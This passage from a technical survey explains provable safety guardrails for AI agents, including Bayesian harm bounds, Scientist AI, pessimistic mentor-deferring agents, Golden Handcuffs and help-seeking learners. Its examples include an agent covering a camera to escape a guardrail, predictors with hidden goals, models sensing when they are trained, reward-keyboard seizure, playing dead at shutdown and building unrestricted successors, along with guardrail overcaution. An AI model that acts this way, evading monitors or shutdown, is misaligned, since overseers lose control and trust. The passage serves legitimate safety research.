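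Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths at $C = 0.1$, because $C$, like the limit in a probabilistic shield, applies to one step at a time. If every arm the agent pulled had a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93%. Keeping the total risk for the episode to 10% would require a limit of about 0.42% per step, or about 0.001% if the episode lasted 10,000 steps.

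### Conditions that are hard to meet

The proofs fail if the true theory is missing from the set. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an agent that considers only two theories, which are equally biased in opposite directions. Suppose the first puts the chance of heads at 60% and the second at 40%. After 10,000 flips, it is ordinary to have 100 more heads than tails, and this makes the first theory about $4 \times 10^{17}$ times more probable than the second. Later, tails will outnumber heads, and the agent will switch infinitely often between being almost certain of one false theory and almost certain of the other. If only one of the theories predicts harm from some action, the guardrail will allow that action in some periods and forbid it in others, although nothing about the world has changed.

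Computation is another obstacle. A program can update 1,024 theories one by one, but with 100 hidden bits instead of ten there would be about $10^{30}$ theories, too many to update this way. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior and to search for cautious theories quickly at run time. But the theorem applies only to the exact posterior, and they leave open how to correct for the network's errors.

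Such errors are especially dangerous when an agent chooses the actions. Suppose the estimator wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, at random. An agent that considers 10,000 harmful actions then has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the estimator approves. If harmful actions also earn high rewards, as in the exploding bandit, training encourages the agent to find the ones the estimator wrongly approves.

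The bound can also be far too high. A simple theory may predict harm from a harmless action and still fit any amount of data. If the guardrail blocks the action, the agent never collects the evidence that would show that it is harmless. Bengio and colleagues give no limit on this overcaution, but suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

### Harm and recorded harm

Suppose a camera in the kitchen logs every broken vase. Theory A defines harm as a vase breaking, and theory B defines it as the camera logging a break. As long as the camera works, both theories predict the log equally well, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their priors.

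Now suppose the robot covers the camera and pushes a vase in a way that breaks it 90% of the time. The log stays empty. Theory A gave an empty log a probability of 10%, and theory B gave it 100%. If the theories started with equal probability, A's posterior falls to about 9% after one such event and to about 1% after two. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the guardrail then drops A and no longer counts breaking vases behind a covered camera as harm. The theorem does not apply, because the data no longer come from the theory that describes real harm.

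Bengio and colleagues propose preventing the first act of tampering. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the plausible set very probably contains both theories while the camera still works. The guardrail uses the highest forecast of harm from the set, so if A also counts covering the camera as harm, A's forecast alone can block that action. The defence therefore depends on a theory that counts tampering as harm before any has happened.

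### What counts as harm

The theorems leave the definition of harm open, and a theory can include an interpretation of what people meant. Suppose the owner told the robot not to damage anything valuable. One theory counts only electronics as valuable, and another counts anything breakable. While both are plausible, the guardrail applies the stricter reading, so nobody has to list vases in advance. This works only if some plausible theory counts vases as valuable and somebody supplies data that bear on harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. They mention the more specific frameworks for quantifying harm in Richens and colleagues (2022) and Beckers and colleagues (2023) but adopt neither.

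Treating harm as an event ignores what would have happened otherwise. If a vase is already falling and the robot tries to catch it and misses, the vase breaks and $H = 1$. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) instead define a person as harmed if the chosen action leaves them worse off than a reference action would have. By this definition, the robot that missed the vase did no harm relative to doing nothing. The harm rate is the share of people harmed, and the harm value is the average loss, counting people who lose nothing as zero.

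Li and colleagues give an example in which four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but on average it leaves half the patients worse off than medication would have. Using surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and the average harm rate to a quarter. To discourage harm, they subtract $\beta$ times the harm rate from each outcome. At the second decision, surgery gains 0.25 per patient but harms half of them, so medication scores higher once $\beta$ exceeds 0.5.

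No patient receives both treatments at once, so we can't observe directly who was harmed. Li and colleagues assume a form for the relation between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments, including a correlation $\rho$ that can't be estimated from the data. Suppose surgery is better by 1 on average and outcomes under each treatment are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The harm rate is then about 13% if $\rho = 0.9$, 36% if $\rho = 0$, and 40% if $\rho = -0.9$. They recommend trying a range of values for $\rho$, but a designer who wants a guarantee would have to use the one that gives the highest harm rate.

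### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, in June 2025. Its main project is Scientist AI, a Bayesian predictor that could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed the design. It argues for keeping a posterior over theories because several theories usually fit the same data, and a system that commits to one can be wrong and overconfident.

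LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a version in which a generator proposes hypotheses and an estimator assigns them probabilities. The training data label claims with their sources. Given "Newton said he had an apple", for example, the system should learn to explain why he said it without assuming it is true. This is meant to let the system learn from human writing without absorbing the writers' errors and goals.

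*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a formal safety case for the estimator. It addresses the risk that a predictor acquires hidden goals and distorts its forecasts of harm to achieve them. The paper requires training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that training may reward accurate predictions but never their effects on the world. For example, developers could not choose between two versions of the predictor by comparing their errors after deployment, because a version might reduce its errors by making the world more predictable.

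Their theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Take the randomly initialised predictors that exist before training and sort them into bands by training loss, which measures their distance from the ideal posterior. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and let $C$ be a limit on the factor by which training can raise that share. Then, at every step of training,

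$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \cdot R$$

If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines because $C$ is defined to be large enough to make the inequality true in each band. The bound depends on the sizes of $C$ and $R$, neither of which is directly computable in practice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. However, the share is this small almost entirely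 because the example does. If a single flaw could cause all 10,000 errors and one predictor in 100 had it, the share would be 1%. Searching for dangerous predictors could refute a small $R$, but as they note, failing to find any would not confirm it.

The argument that $C$ is small depends on consequence invariance, which they define through symmetry. If two possible futures are interchangeable under the prior, training must not favour predictors that lead to one over the other. Their example is a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step and is more likely to move up if the predictor forecasts a rise. A symmetric predictor can't pull the number towards 5 from both sides, since it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still pull the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

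This safety case is in some ways weaker than the bounds from 2024. It measures danger by the ideal posterior instead of the true theory, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. Its guardrail also averages over theories again. The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, with and without the answer, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a limit. Suppose the theory of the cracked vase has a posterior of 0.1% and gives a 50% risk of harm from the push, while the other theories put the risk at 0.1% whatever the robot does. Approving the push raises the average risk from 0.1% to about 0.15%, an increase of 0.41 in log-odds. A limit of 0.5 would allow the push, but a plausible set with $\alpha = 0.00005$ would block it.

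This limit also applies to one answer at a time. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.1 and the increases added up, a risk of one in a million would become about 2.2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the whole sequence of approved answers is safe enough under the ideal posterior. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be wrong in an emergency.

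A forecast can also change the event it describes. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will see the answer, so either 10% or 90% could turn out to be correct if forecast. In the Scientist AI design, ordinary code with audited rules chooses among such answers. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the predictor report the smallest set of probabilities that remains correct however people narrow it down. In simple cases, this set is the interval between the probability without any forecast and the value that repeated forecasting would settle on. If the startup's chance without a forecast were 30% and repeated forecasts drove it down to 10%, the answer would be 10% to 30%.

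LawZero has so far published more theory than algorithms or experimental results. The safety case lists requirements for attributing claims to sources but contains no finished algorithm for doing it, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the experiments on its assumptions as proposals. One experiment on LawZero's research page tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not Scientist AI itself. The models could detect when researchers had masked their internal activations or added noise to them, often with perfect accuracy. Since some training methods also mask activations, a model might use this ability to recognise when it is being trained.

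In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany to continue developing the system. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that developers could attach to existing models. The guardrail would have to judge actions proposed by capable agents that may have learned to exploit its errors, but the 2026 safety case does not cover adversarial queries.

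## A pessimistic agent that hands control to a mentor

A guardrail needs forecasts of harm, so somebody has to supply data relevant to harm. A coffee robot could do without such data if it refused to be the first to do anything. It would leave the vase alone because it has never seen anyone break one, and it would need no definition of damage. A mentor would take any unprecedented steps. Michael Cohen and several co-authors have proved theorems based on this idea for agents that start out knowing almost nothing about the world. One of their results shows why such an agent needs a mentor.

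### Why thorough exploration is fatal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*) consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning every world a program could simulate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's expected future reward must approach the best it could still get from its current position. This requirement is weak, because an agent that has ruined its prospects meets it easily. Yet they prove that any agent meeting it will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or become unable to.

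Suppose a kitchen has a red switch, and each press has a 1% chance of burning out the coffee robot. The robot presses it 50 times and then never again. Now imagine a second kitchen that behaves exactly like the first until the 51st press, after which every reward is 1, the maximum, forever. If a program can simulate the first kitchen, a slightly longer program can simulate the second, so an asymptotically optimal robot has to do well in both. A robot that stops at 50 presses has the same experiences in both kitchens, so in the second it permanently gets less reward than it could and is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any other number of presses, so an asymptotically optimal robot keeps pressing the switch for as long as it exists, and its chance of surviving 1,000 presses is about 0.004%.

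The full lemma covers every computable way of acting, for any number of steps, from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Its one assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven, is that no course of action in the real world brings near-maximal rewards forever. An agent that had found such a course could stop exploring. A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

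An agent avoids destruction only if, after some point, no recognisable situation gives it even a small fixed chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a person or an autopilot in that position would have lost most of the ability to act. They accept that the word does not fit a chess program.

The theorem applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable world in advance. If an engineer who knows the wiring tells the robot that the switch does nothing useful, the robot never has to press it. Without such knowledge, the robot has to give up on optimality to avoid pressing it. One of the three authors made a similar choice as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough but never tested it, accepting that he might be missing out.

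Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information it expects to gain from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the limit it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of handing over goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues prefer this approach to having a mentor watch and veto the agent's actions, because some dangerous sequences of actions are too complex for a person to recognise or to carry out by accident. But when Mentee acts on its own, it maximises expected reward, so it may still do something dangerous that the mentor never did.

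### AIXI and the universal prior

An agent that considers every computable world needs a prior over all of them. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, gives each $n$-bit program for a world a weight of $2^{-n}$, the probability of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

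This universal prior makes realizability much easier to satisfy. In the earlier example, the robot became confident in a false hypothesis because none of its hypotheses included flowers in the vase. Under the universal prior, adding a 20-bit rule about flowers to a program makes the program about a million times less probable at the start, but doesn't rule it out. But nobody can compute the prior exactly, because some programs run forever without producing their next output, and no general procedure can identify them all.

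AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, because it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has a discount factor of 0.9 and two levers. One lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never switches to 1. Trying the second lever once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the lever will ever give a reward falls below 1%. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent keeps pulling the first lever.

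This caution protects AIXI only when it doesn't expect exploring to increase its reward. If it predicts that a new scheme will yield more reward on average, it will carry out the scheme, whether or not the designers intended it.

### Planning for the worst of the probable worlds

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that ranks its world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$. The agent then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

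Suppose the robot's usual route is worth 0.7, and it is considering a shortcut behind the counter. The shortcut is worth 0.9 under one model, which has a posterior of 70%, and 0.8 under a second, which has 25%. Under a third, which has 5%, the shortcut leads to zero reward forever. If $\beta = 0.9$, the robot keeps the first two models and takes the shortcut, but if $\beta = 0.97$, it keeps all three and stays on its usual route.

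To decide when to ask for help, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior. It calculates what the mentor would earn in that world, and the mentor acts if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive number. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.8, the agent's worst-case value is 0.7, and the random number is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the mentor acts 5% of the time. The mentor also acts whenever every option has a worst-case value of zero.

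Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that it asks for help less and less often. Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. Let $\mu$ be the true world, and let $\mu_E$ be a world that is identical until $E$ happens and yields zero reward from then on. Before $E$ happens, both worlds predict the same observations, so the ratio of their posteriors stays fixed. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent keeps $\mu_E$ in its set. Any action that triggers $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or hands over to the mentor.

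The true world's posterior may still fall by bad luck, and $\mu_E$'s would fall with it. To limit this risk, Cohen and Hutter use the same kind of inequality as Bengio and colleagues' plausible set. With $w(\mu_E)$ for the prior weight of $\mu_E$, the result is

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ before it has happened}) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

If $\mu_E$ takes 20 bits to specify, keeping the risk within 1% requires $1-\beta$ to be below about one in 105 million. The agent must then consider almost every world that fits the data at all. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the actions for a long time first, so that the true world starts out with a high probability, which raises $\mu_E$'s weight in the same proportion.

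Nobody has to write $E$ down. The set of world-models only has to include $\mu_E$, which it does if a program could check for $E$ within the time limit that defines the set. For example, $E$ could be "the agent does something the mentor would never do". If a program can check for that within the limit, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never do such a thing. Designers of language models pursue a similar aim by penalizing departures from a trusted base policy. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes this penalty as standard practice.

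The agent can still behave differently from its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so a statistical test could distinguish it from the mentor. Cohen and Hutter welcome this difference because the agent has found an improvement that the mentor missed.

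Cohen and Hutter also argue, informally, that pessimism discourages tampering with rewards. Suppose operators type in the agent's reward at a keyboard, and the agent considers two hypotheses, that the reward is whatever number someone enters or that it is the operators' satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses values seizing the keyboard no more highly than it would if it were sure of the second, and the operators would presumably be dissatisfied. They do not consider this argument conclusive.

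### Golden Handcuffs

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen proposed a successor, named Golden Handcuffs after the benefits that make it costly for an employee to leave a job. The new agent maximises expected reward, as AIXI does, instead of planning for the worst case. Real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes worlds where a reward can be as low as $-L$, for some large $L$.

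An agent that already earns 0.8 per step can gain at most 0.2 per step from a new action. If it assigns probability $p$ to the action leading to $-L$ forever, the action is worth at most $1 - (L+1)p$ per step. With $L = 1{,}000$, the agent will not try the action if $p$ is above about one in 5,000. An agent that has been earning 0.1 would accept a risk of up to about one in 1,100, so good experience makes the agent more cautious.

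If even the best available action has an expected value of $-1$ or less, a mentor takes over. No value is ever negative in the true world, so a value this low means that the predictor assigns a non-negligible probability to disaster. When $L = 1{,}000$, a probability of about 0.2% is enough to bring in the mentor.

The agent also hands over control at random to learn. At step $t$, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, it picks one of its mentors, who then acts for $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the probability is 10% at step 1,000 and the mentor acts for about 12 steps. At step one million, the probability is 1% and the mentor acts for about 23 steps. The proof shows that these learning periods take up, on average, at most 35% of the first million steps and 5% of the first billion. At all other times, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value, and it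 plans as though it would never hand over control.

The capability theorem compares the agent with whichever mentor would do best from the agent's current position. Let $d_t$ be the agent's shortfall in value at step $t$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t^2\right] = O\left(T^{2/3}\ln T\right)$$

The sum grows more slowly than $T$, so the average squared shortfall goes to zero. The sum of the unsquared shortfalls is at most of order $T^{5/6}\sqrt{\ln T}$, which is also sublinear. Cohen and Hutter had guaranteed only that the agent would eventually catch up. The theorem requires the true world to have positive prior probability, and it does not cover mentors whom the agent almost never picks.

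The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so a robot that has already burnt out has no shortfall. The capability theorem therefore has to be read with a separate guarantee that the agent does not get into such a position by its own choice.

### Why the agent never goes first

The safety guarantee depends on how easy an event is to describe. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell from the agent's history whether $E$ has just occurred. The corollary is that if

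$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the agent never triggers $E$ before a mentor does. The constant $C$ depends on the programming language, but not on the event or the history.

The proof constructs programs that predict disaster. Each uses a short fixed instruction to join two parts. The first is any program that has predicted the world correctly so far. The second is a watcher, which reads the history as it unfolds and stops when $E$ occurs. The combined program makes the same predictions as its first part until the watcher stops, then predicts a reward of $-L$ forever.

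If $E$ has never occurred, these programs fit the data exactly as well as their first parts do. Suppose the fixed instruction takes 10 bits and the watcher takes 20. Just after $E$, the predictor gives a probability of at least $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion, to a reward of $-L$ forever. The value is therefore at most $1 - (L+1)2^{-30}$, which is $-1$ or less if $L$ is at least about 2.1 billion. The agent acts only when its best action has a value above $-1$, so it cannot choose an action that completes $E$.

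Ebtekar and Cohen state the full theorem in terms of stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads the history and stops exactly at the present moment. A low stopping complexity means something easy to describe has just happened. They also define a stopping probability, the chance that a program written by coin tosses stops at that point. A mentor acts if this probability exceeds a constant divided by $L+1$. Along any one history, the stopping probabilities sum to at most 1, because a program can stop only once.

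The protection weakens gradually as $E$ recurs. If $L$ is 1,000 times the minimum for $E$, the agent cannot be responsible for any of the first 36 occurrences. The guarantee does not extend further because programs that predict disaster specifically at the 37th occurrence have too little weight.

Unlike most Bayesian results, this one holds even if the true world is missing from the prior, because the proof uses only the history and the weights of the disaster programs. The result also applies to the first step of the camera example, where a robot covered the camera to hide a broken vase from a Bayesian guardrail. If a short program can detect that the camera has gone dark after a certain movement, and no mentor has ever made that movement, a large enough $L$ stops the robot from making it.

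### The price of a large $L$

Every event the designer wants to cover puts a lower limit on $L$, and $L$ also appears in the bound on how often the agent defers for safety. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of such deferrals is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true world. To bring the value down to $-1$, the predictor must give a probability of at least about $1/L$ to negative rewards in the near future. Each time none arrives, the predictor loses a little confidence in disaster. The evidence it needs in total depends on $w_\mu$, and each deferral supplies an amount proportional to $1/L$.

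For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, $L$ has to be at least $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, even if $C$ is zero, so the bound on deferrals is also at least about $10^{30}$. An agent that made a billion decisions a second would need about 30 trillion years to make that many. One hundred bits is only about 12 characters of ordinary text. A program that recognises a broken vase in a camera image might take a million bits, and $L$ would then have about 300,000 digits.

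The figure of $10^{30}$ is only an upper bound on how often the agent will defer, but the safety theorem also implies a lower bound. A program that predicts disaster at step one million, without referring to any event in the kitchen, is short because the number one million can be written briefly. For step $t$, such programs have a weight of at least about $1/(t \log_2^2 t)$, times a constant. If $L$ is much larger than $t \log_2^2 t$, these programs alone bring the value below $-1$. With $L = 2^{100}$ and a constant of $2^{-10}$, a mentor would choose every action for roughly the first $10^{23}$ steps. This is consistent with the capability theorem, because an agent that always defers can match its mentor.

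The capability bound also gets worse as $L$ grows. One of its terms is $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$, but the sum being bounded never exceeds $T$, so with $L = 1{,}000$ the bound is uninformative until $T$ reaches about $2 \times 10^{20}$ steps. The agent may do well much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Ebtekar and Cohen describe $L$ as a setting that trades performance for safety, and say that experiments are needed to determine whether any value suits real tasks. A moderate $L$ would still block the simplest unprecedented events, but the designer would not know which ones, since no general procedure can compute $K(E)$.

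### Replacing the ideal predictor

The agent's main problem, like AIXI's, is that nobody can compute its predictions. Cohen and Hutter's time limits make the prior computable, but calculating it is still far too slow to be practical. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can replace this calculation, citing research that attributes deep learning's success to how well it approximates the universal prior. Help-seeking methods that assume more about the mentor's policy can avoid the universal prior.

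Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, examines what happens to such guarantees when a learned predictor replaces the ideal one. Training can make the average error small, but the remaining error may be concentrated in worlds with low prior probability or after actions that are rare in the training data. A planner tends to choose those rare actions because training may not have corrected overoptimistic forecasts of their results.

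Suwandi proves that the extra prediction error in a particular world $\mu$ can be of order $\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$. Here $\eta$ is the KL divergence of the learned predictor from the ideal one in training, $\kappa$ is the largest factor by which the agent visits a situation more often than the training policy did, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest description of the world. With $\kappa = 10$, $\eta = 0.001$ bits and $K(\mu) = 20$, this comes to about 10,000. Suwandi's measure of error cannot exceed 200 over 100 steps, so the bound is useless here. There is no better general bound, because infinitely many worlds reach this order of error.

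The results are better for an average over worlds. If the agent has a 1% chance of entering a situation that it visits more than 10 times as often as the training policy did, and $\eta$ is again 0.001, the error in a policy's value is at most about 7% of the range of possible returns. But for Golden Handcuffs, that range runs from $-L$ to 1. With $L = 1{,}000$, a 7% error is about 70, while the threshold for calling a mentor is only $-1$.

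A designer can raise the threshold to allow for the error, and Suwandi derives a version that defers whenever the ideal agent would. This does not restore the safety guarantee. Suwandi gives a counterexample in which an approximate agent makes the same deferral decisions as the ideal agent but does not avoid an event that the ideal agent avoids. The learned predictor also determines the actions between deferrals, and those actions can cause the event.

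### Mentors, useful novelty and successors

Even the ideal agent cannot tell beneficial new events from harmful ones. If the robot could make coffee in a way that no mentor can match, and a short program could recognise the result, the guarantee against unprecedented events would rule out that method. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, which could be programs if formal verification can show that they are safe.

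The safety guarantee depends on the mentors never causing the bad event themselves. An expert who is safe when working alone may not be safe when taking over from someone else. For example, the robot might hand control to a barista while it is carrying boiling water across a wet floor, a situation the barista would never have got into. Ebtekar and Cohen say more research is needed on how far mentors can stay safe after inheriting the results of other policies' actions. Small risks also add up over the learning periods. If a mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, the risk over 345,000 steps, or about 35% of the first million, is about 29%.

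Ebtekar and Cohen compare their mechanism with a shutdown button. One proposal has the agent plan as though nobody will ever press the button, so that it has no reason to protect or disable the button. But such an agent may learn that people expect the button to work and will scrap the agent if it doesn't, which gives it a reason to play dead when someone presses the button. Playing dead could reduce its reward, so it may try to persuade people or gain power to avoid that loss. The Golden Handcuffs agent also plans as though it will never yield control. Ebtekar and Cohen expect it to be more robust because the agent's own forecast triggers the handover, so a mentor can take over after a failure that nobody foresaw and, if necessary, shut the agent down.

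The mentor gains control of only this one agent. If the agent has already built a successor without the handcuffs, the mentor may be unable to stop it. The safety corollary would prevent the agent from building a successor only if a short enough program could recognise that act and no mentor had ever done anything that fits the program's description. "Starts a new program" is too broad a description, because a mentor who writes software does that every day, and a description that picks out only dangerous successors might need far more bits than $L$ covers. Ebtekar and Cohen leave the prevention of unsafe successors to future work.

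## Asking for help or abstaining to avoid irreversible mistakes

The Golden Handcuffs agent decides when to call a mentor using a prior over every computable world, which nobody can compute. An agent doesn't need this prior if the designer assumes more about the mentor, for example that advice for one situation carries over to similar ones. Under such assumptions, researchers have proved regret bounds that hold even when some mistakes are irreversible.

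### Why ordinary regret bounds allow fatal mistakes

Ordinary regret theory assumes that an agent can recover from its mistakes. If an early mistake destroys the coffee robot, every later order goes unserved, so that one mistake makes the regret proportional to the total number of orders.

Exploration makes an irreversible mistake likely. Suppose a robot picks one of four directions at random on 1% of its steps, and one direction leads down a stairwell. Each time it passes the stairwell, it has a 0.25% chance of falling, so the chance of a fall within 1,000 passes is about 92%. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter. Regret bounds that measure performance only on the states an agent reaches don't count entering a trap as a failure.

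### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy's agent can take an action itself or delegate it to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. The advisor must be "$\epsilon$-sane", meaning that it never enters a trap and in every state takes the best long-term action with probability greater than $\epsilon$.

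In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the agent needs to delegate only once. A sane advisor takes the action that leads to Heaven, so the agent can discard the hypothesis under which that action leads to Hell.

In general, the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis over a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise the agent delegates the choice to the advisor. The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, which leaves a small risk of dropping the true one.

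Kosoy proves that the regret, as a share of the highest possible return, is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The number of delegations is typically of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For an agent that plans over about 100 million steps, these factors are 0.01 and 100. But the constants are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the regret bound is uninformative unless the agent plans over more than about 32 million steps, even if every constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified equals 1.

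The agent can do much better than its advisor. For example, if every action is safe, even an advisor that picks actions at random counts as sane, and the agent still learns the best policy. But the proof covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and a robot in a kitchen may never see exactly the same state twice.

### A mentor whose advice carries over

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many situations. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either picks an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y)$ is the probability that action $y$ avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all the rounds minus the agent's:

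$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to go to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, which is much stricter than the usual requirement that the average regret per round go to zero. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to zero. The agent knows $T$ in advance, so it can be more careful when $T$ is larger.

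The mentor's advice has to carry over to similar inputs, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. For some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Doing at $x$ what the mentor would do at $x'$ changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

The agent observes only the mentor's actions, never the payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The bounds therefore hold for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Nobody has to specify that breaking a vase is bad, as long as the mentor avoids breaking vases. But the bounds only limit how much worse the agent does than the mentor. A mentor with a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster per round will almost certainly fail within 10,000 rounds, so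 an agent that also fails has almost no regret.

### Why local generalization is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This is true even if the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent knows all the inputs in advance.

To see why, suppose that $L = 1$ and the agent may ask 1,000 questions in a million rounds. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. This range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is perfectly safe there. The other action's risk rises from zero at the section's edges to one in 20,000 in the middle, as fast as local generalization allows.

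Advice about one section doesn't help the agent in the next. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 sections, and in those it picks the wrong action half the time. Its average risk is about one in 90,000 per round, but its chance of surviving a million rounds is about 0.001%.

The number of sections has to be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With only 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about each one. With a million, the wrong action would carry so little risk that an agent that always chose it would still survive with a probability of about 61% or more.

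### Which mentors an agent can learn from

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a class $\Pi$ that the algorithm knows. With two actions, one of these conditions must also hold:

- $\Pi$ has finite VC dimension $d$, and the inputs are $\sigma$-smooth.
- $\Pi$ has finite Littlestone dimension $d$, in which case an adversary may choose the inputs freely.

The VC dimension of $\Pi$ is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible assignment of actions is matched by some policy in $\Pi$. Suppose a mentor carries coffee straight past any vase at least $\theta$ metres from the robot's path and goes around any closer vase. For a single vase, either action is possible, depending on $\theta$. But no value of $\theta$ makes the mentor go straight past a near vase and around a farther one, so the VC dimension is 1.

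The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner while staying consistent with some policy in $\Pi$. It is infinite for the vase rule, because the adversary can always place the vase in the middle of the remaining range for $\theta$ and declare the learner's guess wrong. If $\theta$ is a whole number of centimetres from 0 to 100, the adversary can force only six mistakes.

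Smoothness prevents this kind of precise placement. Inputs are $\sigma$-smooth if the probability of any set of them is never more than $1/\sigma$ times what it would be under a uniform distribution. If $\sigma = 0.1$ and vases can be up to a metre away, the probability that the next vase is in a particular one-millimetre interval is at most 1%.

Ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic, is known to be possible under these conditions. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to more than two actions by learning a separate yes-or-no rule for each action. They leave open whether finite VC dimension is always enough when an adversary chooses the inputs, but they show that it is enough for some classes with infinite Littlestone dimension.

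### When a new vase is close enough to a known one

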